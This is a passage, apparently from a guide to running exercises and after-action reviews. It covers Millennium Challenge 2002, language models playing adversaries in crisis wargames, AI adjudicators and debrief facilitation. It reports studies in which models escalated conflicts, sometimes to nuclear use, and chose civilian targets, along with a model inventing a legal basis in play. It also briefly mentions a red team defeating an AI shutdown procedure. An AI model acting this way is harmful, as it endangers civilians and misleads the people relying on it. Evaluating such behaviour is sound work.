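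Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that he struck first because the blue side had moved large forces into the Gulf, rebuffed his offers to talk and sent an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. On 26 July he rehearsed his attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and saw no reaction. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights, because he expected the Americans to intercept his communications. His forces then fired missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. By Zenko's account, they sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes.

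Kernan had the ships refloated. The table lists this and the other main interventions, most of them taken from Van Riper's report, with the reasons the organisers gave.

| When | What the organisers did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Let blue forces reach the Gulf unhindered | Blue could not revise its orders before play began |
| After the attack | Refloated the ships | The live landings still had to take place |
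| 28–29 July | Changed the rules for night play twice, the second time letting blue start fights on land but not red | Blue had too few staff for full play at night |
| 29 July | Bypassed Van Riper and had red air defences turn on their radars for blue to hit, with a plan to switch off any that survived | Blue had not yet prepared the way for the landings |
| 29 July to 1 August | Refused red requests to use chemical weapons | They were out of character, and blue's response would need a higher level of secrecy |
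| 5 August | Scripted a surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue lacked the forces to take all four |

Zenko writes that Van Riper stepped down as red commander after six days and stayed as an adviser. In his report, Van Riper argued that any assessment of the new concepts based on results after 29 July should take into account that blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. He thought the event could be presented only as training. He also rated each restriction's effect on the assessment, from minimal to very significant. For instance, he called the pro-American slant of the simulated news a minor problem and the scripting a very significant one. Those ratings make his report much more useful than a general complaint, and any red team could keep a similar list during an exercise.

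The organisers defended themselves in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a press briefing. Kernan said he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. A real force facing contaminated ground would have waited or landed elsewhere, but his troops could do neither. He also disputed that the sinking was a fair fight. The live ships had to keep to fixed sea lanes, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match, so it sat close to shore instead of over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they had been attacking commercial traffic.

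These are serious objections to the ship count. Van Riper reports one correction, in which a retired naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile after a modelling fault was discovered. This saved only one cruiser. But the officer did not correct for the fleet's position, so it is impossible to say how many ships would have survived in the open sea.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the Command's experiments, argued instead that Van Riper had confused an opposing force with a red team, whose job in Cash's view is to attack a concept from its first draft. The distinction is sound, but it does little to support his case, because an opposing force's win over people using a concept is evidence about that concept. Cash himself drew a lesson from the attack, saying that the new intelligence tool should have warned the blue staff and that "obviously, it failed".

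Refloating the ships was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting to train and there was more to learn after the first ten minutes. The later scripting was acceptable for a rehearsal of the landings but a poor way to test whether they would succeed against a determined enemy. Kernan denied having preconceived anything, but the Command's own final report, as quoted by Zenko, says the organisers constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted".

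The scripting probably did less damage to the official conclusions than the popular account suggests. Zenko says that officials claimed to have validated all 11 major concepts, but at the briefing Kernan put forward only two of his four main concepts and said that effects-based operations, a central part of the hypothesis, was not ready. Much of what he praised was communications equipment and a standing headquarters staff, and a scripted battle can still show whether equipment such as a video link works.

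Public understanding suffered more. The Spokesman-Review reports that the official account described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper had classified his own report as secret. According to the National Security Archive (2024), its researcher Nate Jones requested the report in 2013, and it came out in 2024.

The organisers could have avoided most of the quarrel by writing a rule in July. If the red team won early, the evaluators would record the result and end the test. The organisers would then start a second event, labelled as training, in which the red team followed orders. An AI company can do the same if its red team defeats the shutdown procedure early and the press office still needs to practise.

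### AI systems as players

Organisers can also give the adversary's role to an AI system, which is cheaper than a group of experts and available at any hour. Most early studies went further and let language models make decisions for every side. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of simulated nations and found that all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, occasionally to the point of using nuclear weapons.

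Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. All three models selected civilian targets, but LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, and the average score for simulated casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The choice of model therefore partly determines how brutal the adversary will be. Newer models may behave differently, so these numbers are mainly a reason to test the chosen model before the exercise.

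In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a game with human players against an AI adversary. As *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf model, identified as ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The allies had 30 minutes in each of five turns to agree on a response by majority. The model received the same scenario information and returned a single Russian decision, which a gamemaster checked only for obvious errors.

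The Institute's prompt specified how much weight the model should give to Russian priorities and institutions. It also included a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and sent deniable underwater craft. The allies split between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés, and four outside experts on Russia who reviewed the game, recognised much of this as Russian practice.

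The experts also found the adversary too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and they thought the real Kremlin was more volatile and more sensitive to humiliation. Some participants felt the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the model's training, and notes that the prompt left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

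So the organisers had accidentally steered their own red team. If a model loses points for escalation and then avoids open war, that mostly shows it can follow the prompt. The organisers could use the test for a steered scenario here too, running the model several times before the game against different NATO moves to see whether it ever backs down, holds firm or escalates. They could then repeat the runs without the penalty.

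Wolfe concludes that the model created difficult, realistic trade-offs, as a human red team would. That is plausible, but the Institute did not run the same crisis with human experts playing Russia. The attachés' reactions show that the model was a demanding opponent, which is enough for training, but they are weak evidence of what Russia would do.

The model also made some plain mistakes in the game. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. Human players also bluff and make mistakes, but a reviewer can ask them whether a move was a bluff or a mistake. In its short rationales, the model mostly described what a move achieved and seldom explained why it was better than the alternatives.

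Wolfe recommends setting the AI adversary's objective at the start, where the gamemaster can see it, and making the model list the options it rejected each turn. This would help, but a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it made the decision. The organisers should also keep the exact model version, the full prompt and every output, including any the gamemaster corrected, so that a reviewer can rerun a disputed turn. If an AI system stands in for one of the company's executives, the reviewer should leave its choices out of any conclusion about what the company would do.

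## Recording decisions and ruling on their results

Someone has to record what participants know during an exercise, because once they learn how it turned out, they can't reliably recall what they knew earlier. In a simulation game, the record also has to include the adjudicator's rulings.

### What observers write down

The basic unit is the decision record, a dated entry that states a decision, who made it, what they knew, the options they considered and the reason they gave. The example below comes from the invented exercise about releasing a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. It includes a few extra fields to help reviewers.

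| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Decision 7, 14:32 |
| Decision | Delay the launch by two weeks and repeat the hospital-network test |
| Who decided | The chief executive, with the safety lead and the head of sales in the room |
| What they knew | The first test result (delivered at 13:50) and the rival's launch date (from the head of sales) |
| What had not reached them | The test often gives false alarms. The safety lead knew this but did not mention it |
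| Options considered | Release on time, release without the ability to run code, delay |
| Reason given | "I would rather explain a late launch than a hospital outage" |
| Result they expected | The rival launches first, but the largest customer waits |
| Objections | The head of sales wanted to release without the ability to run code |
| Ruling | 14:50: the largest customer cancels its contract |

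The chief executive does not know what they are missing, so an observer who has read everyone's briefing has to fill in the line about what had not reached them. In this example, the line changes the finding. The delay was sensible given what the chief executive knew, and the review needs to investigate why the safety lead kept quiet about the false alarms.

The idea of recording the expected result comes from *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011), a set of notes for a wargaming conference. It suggests that analysts compare what players hoped an action would achieve with what it did achieve, and the message they meant to send with the message the other side received. For example, the executives may delay a launch to show the regulator that they are careful, while the person playing the regulator takes the delay as an admission that the model is dangerous. To catch this difference, the observer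 has to ask the executives what they expect before the adjudicator rules.

Downes-Martin also wants to know why players did not make certain decisions. An observer who records only announcements will miss these cases, so it helps to make an entry whenever a group drops an option it has seriously discussed or lets a deadline pass. Observers should keep what they saw separate from their interpretation of it. For example, they might record that the chief executive asked twice whether the test was reliable, and leave for the review any conclusion that the chief executive lost confidence in the safety team.

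US Army observers put the date and time on each note so that a senior observer can merge several people's notes into one account. Suppose the observer in the sales office writes that the customer offered at 14:20 to wait a month, and the observer in the boardroom writes that the chief executive made a decision at 14:32 without mentioning the offer. Together, the notes show that news of the offer had not reached the boardroom 12 minutes after it was made. If one observer's watch is 15 minutes slow, the merged account may put the two events in the wrong order, so the organisers should have everyone synchronise their clocks before play. When a facilitator skips the scenario ahead two weeks, observers need to record both the real time and the scenario time.

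### Why memory cannot replace the record

No participant sees the whole exercise. In *Improved Tactical Engagement Simulation Training Techniques*, the Army Research Institute warned that a leader who critiques a mock battle from partial knowledge will probably leave out important events and reconstruct the battle wrongly. The Institute therefore had the senior controller check his observations with the other controllers before the review began. Likewise, the safety lead in an AI deployment exercise does not know what the head of sales heard on the phone, though executives in one office building may feel better informed than soldiers in a wood.

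People's memories also tend to shift once they know the result. If the adjudicator rules that the model has shut down a hospital, an executive who expressed a mild doubt at two o'clock may sincerely remember it at five as a firm objection. The group can then end up with a false account that only the note from two o'clock can correct.

Even an honest account of someone's reasons, given immediately, can be wrong. Downes-Martin quotes research on intelligence failures which found that "people are not aware of the reasons that move them". The chief executive may have delayed the launch because a colleague looked frightened, without realising it. The decision record contains only the reason the chief executive gave, though they gave it before anyone knew the outcome. A reviewer should check the "reason given" against the person's other decisions.

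Software could take some of the notes, though most research on after-action reviews has used it for other purposes. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser, 2024) examined 91 empirical studies covering 113 reviews. Technology was typically used to help people perform the task itself, as a simulator does (92% of cases), or to help provide feedback on the task (52%). Keiser concluded that it is hard to determine how best to use technology in these reviews and that there is little guidance on doing so.

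The percentages measure how often researchers used technology for each purpose, not whether it improved the reviews. For an AI exercise, an automatic transcript would probably be useful because it captures exact words and times. It would not show whether the chief executive had opened the message containing the test result, or that the safety lead started to speak and then decided not to. Observers who no longer have to write down every sentence can watch for these things.

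### Rigid, semi-rigid and free rulings

Suppose a company in a simulation game takes its model offline for a week. Wargamers have three main ways to decide how many customers leave.

In rigid adjudication, rules written before play determine the results. Under one such rule, a company might lose 5% of its customers for each week it is offline, and the adjudicator applies that figure. In semi-rigid adjudication, the adjudicator starts from the rule but may change the result. They might raise the loss to 8% because a rival has just cut its prices, and record the reason. In free adjudication, the adjudicator relies on professional judgement and has no figure to start from.

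Rules leave less room for the adjudicator's biases, and two teams that do the same thing will get the same result. But a rulebook cannot anticipate everything inventive players may try. If the company lends its customers engineers for the week, the 5% rule does not cover it, while a free adjudicator can at least think about whether it would work.

According to Epstein, the Prussian army's umpires settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, adds that semi-rigid and free methods became more popular as wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870. Slowness is a good reason to abandon the tables in the middle of a game, but it does not show that the umpires' judgement was more accurate.

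Organisers can also have a panel make the rulings. Epstein describes a version that the wargamer Tom Mouat recommends for high-level policy games. Each member privately estimates an action's chance of success, and all of them reveal their estimates at once so that junior members can't copy the most senior one. A panel of fewer than about 20 uses the median, because one extreme estimate can shift the average a lot. If five members say 5%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%, the average is 54% but the median is 65%. The organisers also record the spread of estimates, because strong disagreement among experts may be more interesting than the ruling.

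### The adjudicator as the dominant player

Downes-Martin argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in games about new kinds of crisis, though people often think of adjudicators as referees who only apply the rules.

He begins with tactical battles, where physics limits how far a shell can fly and a long record of small engagements indicates how such fights usually end. The adjudicator can therefore work out the possible results and roll dice to choose between them. There has never been an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the adjudicator has no such record to use. The adjudicator must first decide what could happen, then what did happen, and finally how much of it to tell each team. All the players' later decisions depend on these choices.

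The adjudicator may know no more about the subject than the players. Organisers often bring in expert advisers, but Downes-Martin asks why the advisers are not playing instead if they understand the problem better than the players do. He adds that organisers tend to choose senior people, whose past success can make them overconfident about situations nobody has experienced.

As a remedy, he proposes that analysts study the adjudicators as they study the players, and that they pay more attention to players' beliefs than to their decisions. People are poor at predicting what they would do with different information, but they hold on to their beliefs even when the evidence is against them. The organisers of a 2009 nuclear wargame at the US Naval War College focused on beliefs by collecting the messages that players meant to send and the messages their opponents received. They did not analyse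 the adjudicators as players.

The argument about adjudicators is convincing for AI exercises. Nobody has good statistics on how a government would respond if a model shut down a hospital, so whoever rules on that question is making up the answer. The argument about decisions goes too far if organisers apply it to every exercise. If a safety lead fails to pass on a warning, that is useful to know whether or not the same person would fail to in a real crisis. Downes-Martin also treats it as a hypothesis that beliefs in a game predict beliefs in real life, and he warns that people's statements about their own beliefs are unreliable. His 2013 article of the same name limits the criticism to games that explore new or poorly understood problems, not games that teach officers about familiar ones.

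To follow his advice, the organisers can have an observer sit with the adjudicators and keep a decision record for them too. For the 14:50 ruling, the observer might record that the adjudicators also considered having the customer wait a month, assumed the customer's deadline was fixed because a former sales manager said so, and told the head of sales at once but the chief executive ten minutes later. A reviewer can question each of these choices. If the record contains only "the customer cancels its contract", the company may spend the debrief discussing how to keep customers when the problem was one person's guess about a deadline.

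### An experiment with AI judges

AI systems now make these rulings in some exercises. This helps a reviewer because an AI system can rule on an action again with no memory of its first ruling, while a human adjudicator would probably remember the first one.

Epstein used this in the main experiment of his October 2026 preprint. The exercise comes from a series published by his consultancy, the Long Game Project, and covers the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. Its three versions differ in what the actors accept as proof of what the AI agents intended. Epstein used three games of each version, with 42 actions per game and 378 in total. The players follow a fixed script, so they don't change plans after a bad result.

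Every action comes with the player's own estimate of its chance of success and a list of points for and against it. The adjudicator uses these to set a difficulty score and a modifier, which is added to the roll of a 20-sided die. The action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier is at least the difficulty score.

Under the exercise's rulebook, the difficulty is calculated by subtracting the player's estimate from 100, dividing by five, rounding the answer and adding one, so a stated chance of 60% gives a difficulty of 9. The modifier is the number of points in favour minus the number against, capped at three either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

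Epstein kept every die roll as it was and changed only the adjudicator. He gives an example in which the rulebook and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, reach opposite results on the same action:

| | Rulebook | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Player's stated chance of success | 60% | 60% |
| Difficulty | 9 | 12 |
| Modifier | +2 | 0 |
| Die roll | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Result | Success | Failure |

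Under the rulebook, the action, with its modifier of 2, would succeed on a roll of 7 or more, a 70% chance. Gemini's ruling requires 12 or more, a 45% chance. The two lead to different results only on a roll of 7 to 11, which happens a quarter of the time. On any other roll, a reviewer looking only at successes and failures would not notice the disagreement. Judges therefore disagree about the odds more often than a count of changed outcomes suggests.

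The experiment used four methods of ruling on results. The rigid method used only the rulebook. In the semi-rigid method, an AI judge started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits, giving its reasons. In the free method, the judge set the difficulty itself and treated the player's estimate as just another claim. Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 were the judges for these two methods. In the fourth method, Gemini, Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 formed a panel, and the ruling used the median of their estimates.

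Epstein then reran the two single judges on the same actions with the same dice to see how often each would give a different ruling. He did not rerun the panel.

| Adjudicator | Outcomes that changed on a second run | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's | Net change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 19 of 378 | -13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 18 of 378 | +8 |
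| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 47 of 378 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 44 of 378 | -20 |
| Panel of four | Not run again | 40 of 378 | +8 |

As Epstein acknowledges, a judge that starts from a rule was bound to be more consistent than one that rules freely, but the experiment measures the gap. When Opus ruled freely, about one outcome in six depended on which run the organisers happened to use. Neither judge was more consistent when ruling freely in any of the nine games, although Gemini was equally consistent both ways in three.

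When they ruled freely, Opus and Gemini disagreed on 17.5% of outcomes, but two judges with identical views would still have disagreed on about 14.7%, because each judge sometimes rules differently on the same case. The remaining 3 or so percentage points might reflect a real difference between them. The gap was also about 3 points when they adjusted the rulebook, but nine games are too few to be sure that either gap is real. Organisers should probably spend more time writing a good rule for an AI adjudicator than comparing products.

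Both judges received the same semi-rigid instructions, but Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9% of its rulings and Opus in only 16.4%. Surprisingly, Opus was more consistent on a second run. A reviewer who reads that an adjudicator "followed the rules with some discretion" should ask how often it used that discretion.

### When the totals hide the changes

Under the rulebook, 271 of the 378 actions succeeded, compared with 279 under the panel's rulings. The panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but most of these changes cancelled out in the totals. Each change still mattered to the player affected, such as a regulator whose inspection now failed. A reviewer therefore has to compare the rulings one by one to find out whether an adjudicator matters.

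Disagreement among the panel's judges did not help identify which rulings to check. Epstein had predicted that the panel's ruling would differ from the rulebook's more often when the judges disagreed more. It differed in 9.1% of cases when they were close together and 10.5% when they were furthest apart, and the correlation was practically zero. The judges could also say they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. A reviewer with time to check 20 of an AI panel's rulings would do better to pick those that matter most to the findings than those with the lowest confidence scores.

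Anyone who does look at the spread should calculate it from the chances of success, because the difficulties alone can exaggerate disagreement. In one case the four judges set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12. Their modifiers differed too, and the resulting chances were 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%, so the judges who chose 11 and 17 gave the same chance of success.

### Counting the rulings behind a finding

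The exercise had four published findings, each about something that happened in the games. For each finding, Epstein counted how many of the 378 rulings could affect it, then checked in how many of the nine games it still held under the other adjudicators.

| What happened in the game | Rulings behind it | Games under the rulebook | Games under the AI adjudicators, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
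| The lab let outside investigators examine part of the incident | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents took up the earlier agents' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators admitted that an agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the condition on release rests on 190 rulings and held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run. Only one second run, by Gemini ruling freely, reduced that to eight. The finding about the next generation of agents rests on 15 rulings. It changed under four of the six AI adjudicators, and changed again in every second run, rising once and falling three times. These agents resumed the work in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

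Part of the reason is that the two results depend on different numbers of rulings. Suppose an adjudicator changes one ruling in ten. The 190 rulings come to about 21 per game, so about two would change in each. The actors adopt the condition when the total effect of many actions passes a threshold, and two changes will usually leave the total on the same side, especially if one raises it and the other lowers it. But the next generation of agents resumes the work when one particular action succeeds. The 15 rulings on that action come to fewer than two per game, and changing one can reverse the result.

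The count is still only a rough guide. The finding with the fewest rulings, about the investigators' admission, never changed by more than one game. A finding that rests on hundreds of rulings can also be overturned if the total was close to the threshold and the changes all push it in the same direction. Epstein offers the rule as a hypothesis, which is about as much as four findings can support.

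Even so, counting the rulings behind each statement is easy and would improve most exercise reports. In the release exercise, the statement "delay cost us our largest customer" depends on a single ruling, which was based on a former sales manager's opinion about a deadline. The report should list it as an assumption that somebody can check by calling the customer. The statement "the safety lead did not mention the false alarms" depends on no ruling, because an observer watched it happen before the adjudicator had said anything.

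### How much weight the experiment can bear

The experiment measures how often rulings change, but it cannot measure whether they were right, because the exercise has no correct answers. This matters most when comparing the methods. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it starts from the player's own estimate, so an overconfident player who claims a 90% chance of success gets an easy difficulty of 3. On average, the players claimed a 58.5% chance of success and the rulebook gave them 74.3%. If these odds are too generous, a second run would not reveal it, because the rulebook would give the same odds again.

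No human adjudicators ruled on the same actions, so nobody can yet say whether experienced people would be steadier than the AI judges, or whether a human panel would behave like the AI one. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. The AI judges also saw less than a human umpire normally would, since they did not get the full state of the game.

All the actions come from one scripted exercise. In a live game, a player whose inspection fails will try something else, so one changed ruling could lead to a very different ending or make no difference by the last turn. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and Epstein did not fix the exact versions of the models, so some of the differences between a judge's first and second rulings may come from an update by the company that runs the model.

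Nobody has peer-reviewed the preprint, and its author founded a consultancy that could sell more exercises if organisers adopt his methods. He used Anthropic's Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text, and one of the judges being tested was also a Claude model. He discloses all of this and offers his rulings and scripts on request, but he has not released the software that runs the exercise.

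The direction of the main result is probably right, since a judge with a starting figure has less scope to vary and both judges showed the same pattern. The percentages are less likely to hold in a different exercise. An organiser who needs to know how consistent an adjudicator is should measure it.

### What an adjudication statement should report

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes results that depend on an AI judge should add an "adjudication statement" explaining how it made its rulings. He has AI evaluations mainly in mind, but his evidence comes from an exercise, so the proposal suits exercise reports at least as well. It has eight items, adapted here for an exercise:

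1. **The method.** Whether the rulings were rigid, semi-rigid or free, how far the adjudicator could depart from the rules, and whether it could decline to rule.
2. **The adjudicator.** For an AI system, the exact version, the company that served it, its settings and the software around it. For a person, their role, their relevant experience and any stake in the result.
3. **The instructions.** The full text of the rules or prompt, and the order in which the adjudicator saw the actions.
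4. **Agreement between adjudicators.** How often the members of a panel disagreed. If there was only one AI judge, how many rulings change when another company's model takes its place.
5. **The adjudicator's share of the result.** How much depended on judgement and how much anyone could check mechanically, such as whether a message went out before a deadline.
6. **The human check.** Who reviewed a sample of the rulings, how many they reviewed and how often they disagreed.
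7. **The rulings behind each finding.** A number for every main conclusion.
8. **Consistency.** The share of outcomes that change when the same adjudicator rules on the same actions again.

Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment. He did not record the exact model versions or several of their settings, and he had to write "None" under the human check. These omissions are fairly serious, but a reader can see them at a glance, which is the purpose of the form.

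Most of the items take only a few minutes if the organisers have kept their records. Checking consistency requires a second run, and if the adjudicator is human, it may also require a second person who has not heard the first rulings. An organiser who cannot repeat everything can start with the rulings behind the most important finding. For the finding about the next generation of agents, that would have meant repeating 15 of the 378 rulings.

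## Running the debrief

The debrief is the central discussion in an after-action review. Even with a good record of the exercise, someone has to lead the debrief, and trained facilitators often lecture though they know they should ask questions.

### From first reactions to agreed changes

The procedure below follows the four parts of the after-action review and adds a short opening discussion and a step for choosing what to examine. The examples come from the invented exercise in which a chief executive delays a model that may be able to break into hospital networks. The main session lasts two hours and is divided as the Army recommends, with half the time spent on what to do next.

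1. Hold a short discussion as soon as play ends (10 minutes, before the main session). Everyone first writes down what they thought was happening and which decision bothers them most, and then they talk about how it went. Montgomery College describes a similar "reaction phase" in clinical simulation, which lets people release tension so that they can think more objectively afterwards. The facilitator doesn't try to settle any arguments yet.
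2. Reconstruct events from the record (25 minutes). The facilitator restates the aim and takes the group through the observers' merged timeline. The adjudicator explains the main rulings. If someone disputes an entry and no note or log settles the matter, the facilitator marks it as disputed and moves on.
3. Choose two or three decisions to examine (5 minutes). Good candidates are decisions that affected the aim and could come up again at work. The safety lead's silence about the false alarms qualifies. The largest customer's cancellation does not, because it depended on an adjudicator's guess.
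4. Discuss the causes (30 minutes). The group asks what each person knew and why the choice seemed reasonable, and continues until it reaches something the company can change. "The safety lead kept quiet" is too early to stop. "The launch form has no space for a test's false-alarm rate" is about right.
5. Agree on changes (60 minutes). An hour may seem generous, but only a vague resolution such as "communicate better" is quick to agree. The group has to decide who will change the launch form, by when, and what the executives should do if nobody knows the false-alarm rate.

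The U.S. Army Combined Arms Center suggests two hours for a battalion, though it tells commanders to put the quality of the training before keeping to time. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) allows almost as long for platoons and companies, which are much smaller. The suggested times on its proposed form for rating reviews add up to 117 minutes. An organiser with only an hour should examine one decision properly instead of rushing through three.

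### What the facilitator does

The facilitator's main task is to get others to explain what happened. The Combined Arms Center has facilitators tell the group at the start that respectful disagreement is fine, and then speak only when necessary. Facilitators refer to "the platoon leader" instead of naming the lieutenant, and they don't tell soldiers what was good or bad. But they also have to stop the group from skipping over its mistakes. If nobody mentions the false alarms, for example, the facilitator should ask about them.

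The guide also usefully recommends refreshments, shelter and seats that don't face the sun. Salter and Klein watched one review in which soldiers fidgeted on bleachers in cold and rain while the facilitator carried on at the same pace.

Small changes in wording can determine whether anyone answers. Salter and Klein found that phrases such as "Talk me through it" encouraged people to talk, while yes-or-no questions made it easy for them to stop. The examples here apply their observations to the release exercise.

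| Closes the discussion | Why | Opens it |
|---|---|---|
| "Did everyone understand the test result?" | People can say yes and leave it there | "What did you think the result meant when it arrived?" |
| "Could the chief executive explain the delay?" | The official version comes first | "Can someone talk us through the half hour before the decision?" |
| "Shouldn't you have mentioned the false alarms?" | It invites a defence or an apology | "What were you weighing up when you saw the result?" |
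| "When I ran a launch, we always phoned the customer" | The subject is now the facilitator's career | "Has anyone here dealt with a customer in that position?" |

Facilitators also shut down discussion by answering their own questions. Few of the facilitators Salter and Klein observed had learned to let a silence continue. If nobody replies, a facilitator can rephrase the question once and then wait, even if it becomes uncomfortable.

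### Hearing junior people and the red team first

Senior people can determine the group's version of events without meaning to. For example, once the chief executive has called a delay a careful response to a test, an analyst who thought the test was unreliable has to contradict the boss or say nothing.

The most effective facilitators in Salter and Klein's study began the unit's self-assessment with the lowest-ranking soldiers. The first few comments came with difficulty, but all the drivers and gunners had some ideas, which their leaders then confirmed or disputed. Starting with the lowest ranks also helps when the group reviews the plan. A platoon leader will describe the mission correctly even if the plan never reached the drivers, and asking a driver first may reveal that gap.

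The red team should explain its attack after the defenders have described what they believed was happening, and before the chief executive comments. Suppose the red team sent the executives a fake message from their largest customer. If it reveals the trick first, some defenders may decide that they had suspected it all along. A chief executive who comments before hearing from the red team may explain the attack wrongly, and others may then hesitate to reopen the subject.

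In formal Army reviews, the Combined Arms Center has the opposing commander explain the enemy plan on the same map that the friendly commander used, so that soldiers can see how the two plans interacted. An AI company's red team could mark its actions on the observers' timeline. The organisers should arrange the red team's attendance in advance. Salter and Klein note that platoon and company reviews rarely included opposing soldiers, whose attendance takes some coordination.

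Speaking first can be risky for junior people. *Laborious but Elaborate* notes that clinical debriefs bring together people of different professions and ranks who may have formed a team only for the occasion. They will share information only if they have some psychological safety, meaning confidence that nobody will punish or embarrass them for speaking. A company's crisis team of lawyers, engineers and salespeople is in a similar position. It helps to ask junior staff what they saw instead of what they think of the boss's decision. The facilitator can also read out some notes from the immediate discussion without naming the writers, although people in a team of six may guess who wrote them.

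At the end of an Army review, the facilitator summarises the main points and leaves so that the unit can talk in private. That does little to help someone who is afraid of the unit's leader, because the leader stays in the room. A company could let participants send the reviewer further comments the next day.

### Clinical and airline debriefing

Debriefs for doctors and nurses who train on simulated patients often use a more direct technique. The facilitator describes what the trainee did, says why it was worrying and asks for the trainee's reasoning. In an example from Providence Health Care, a patient has an oxygen saturation of 90% and the trainee does not turn up the oxygen. The facilitator mentions noticing this, explains the concern that the patient needed more oxygen, and asks why the trainee didn't increase it.

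The facilitator might say to the safety lead, "I noticed you knew about the false alarms and didn't mention them. I was worried the chief executive was deciding without that information. What was on your mind?" The remedy depends on the answer. If the lead assumed everybody already knew, a new line on the launch form may be enough. If the lead was afraid the head of sales would use the false alarms as an excuse to launch, that line won't help much.

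Rudolph, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *Debriefing with Good Judgment*, describe their version of this approach as a combination of "rigorous feedback" and "genuine inquiry". From their experience of about 2,000 debriefings, they report that it often leads trainees to reflect and change their behaviour. However, they were judging a method they had developed themselves, and their experience cannot show that it works better than another method.

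The clinical technique conflicts with the Army's advice that facilitators should not tell soldiers what was good or bad. It has the advantage of honesty, since people can usually tell when a facilitator is trying to hide disapproval. But it works only if the facilitator wants to know the answer. A manager who has already decided that the safety lead was careless can use the same words to deliver a reprimand.

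Airline pilots practise whole flights in a simulator, with problems built into the route. In the debrief, the instructor asks the pilots to analyse their own flight, including how they shared information and divided the work, and mainly adds what they missed. Providence Health Care lists a similar clinical method called guided team self-correction. The facilitator presents a benchmark, and the team compares its own performance with it before the facilitator offers any observations.

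The choice between the two depends partly on who knows more. A clinical instructor usually knows what the patient needed. The facilitator of an AI exercise may know less about the model than the safety lead does, and there is no established response to a model that breaks into hospital systems. The airline approach is therefore a sensible default, and the facilitator can use the clinical technique for a decision that everyone is avoiding. This recommendation is a judgement, not a research finding. Paul (2021) notes in *After-Action Reviews* that researchers have studied reviews in aviation much less than in the military and healthcare.

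### Why good facilitators lecture

Salter and Klein examined 40 reviews of platoons and companies at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, 34 on video and six in person. Most of the facilitators knew the steps and were keen to help, and some were close to perfect. But even among the most proficient, many gave too much information, which turned the discussion into a lecture or a critique. Some very senior facilitators had the same difficulty as the novices.

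Prepared slides made the problem worse, because facilitators felt they had to get through all of them. One asked whether the unit had taken any detainees, was told it had not, and discussed detainees anyway. Another kept promoting his own inspection checklist to soldiers who told him they already had one. The Center's class on reviews for new facilitators lasted 80 minutes and used 74 slides, including some with warnings against lecturing.

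When a facilitator began to lecture, the soldiers visibly paid less attention. Reviews usually improved in the final part, when the soldiers assessed their own performance, and in several cases this rescued a review that had been going badly.

Salter and Klein don't say how many facilitators lectured, because a single review was often good in one part and poor in another. They also did not choose the videos they received, and they did not measure whether the units performed better afterwards. Their study is good evidence that training and goodwill don't prevent lecturing, but not of how common it is or how much harm it does.

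Salter and Klein cite an older study that counted leaders' comments and questions in six taped reviews of command groups. The leaders made 1,959 comments and asked only 354 questions. Participation was highest where the leader asked the most questions. Six reviews are very few, and talkative groups may make it easier to ask questions, but the pattern fits what Salter and Klein saw.

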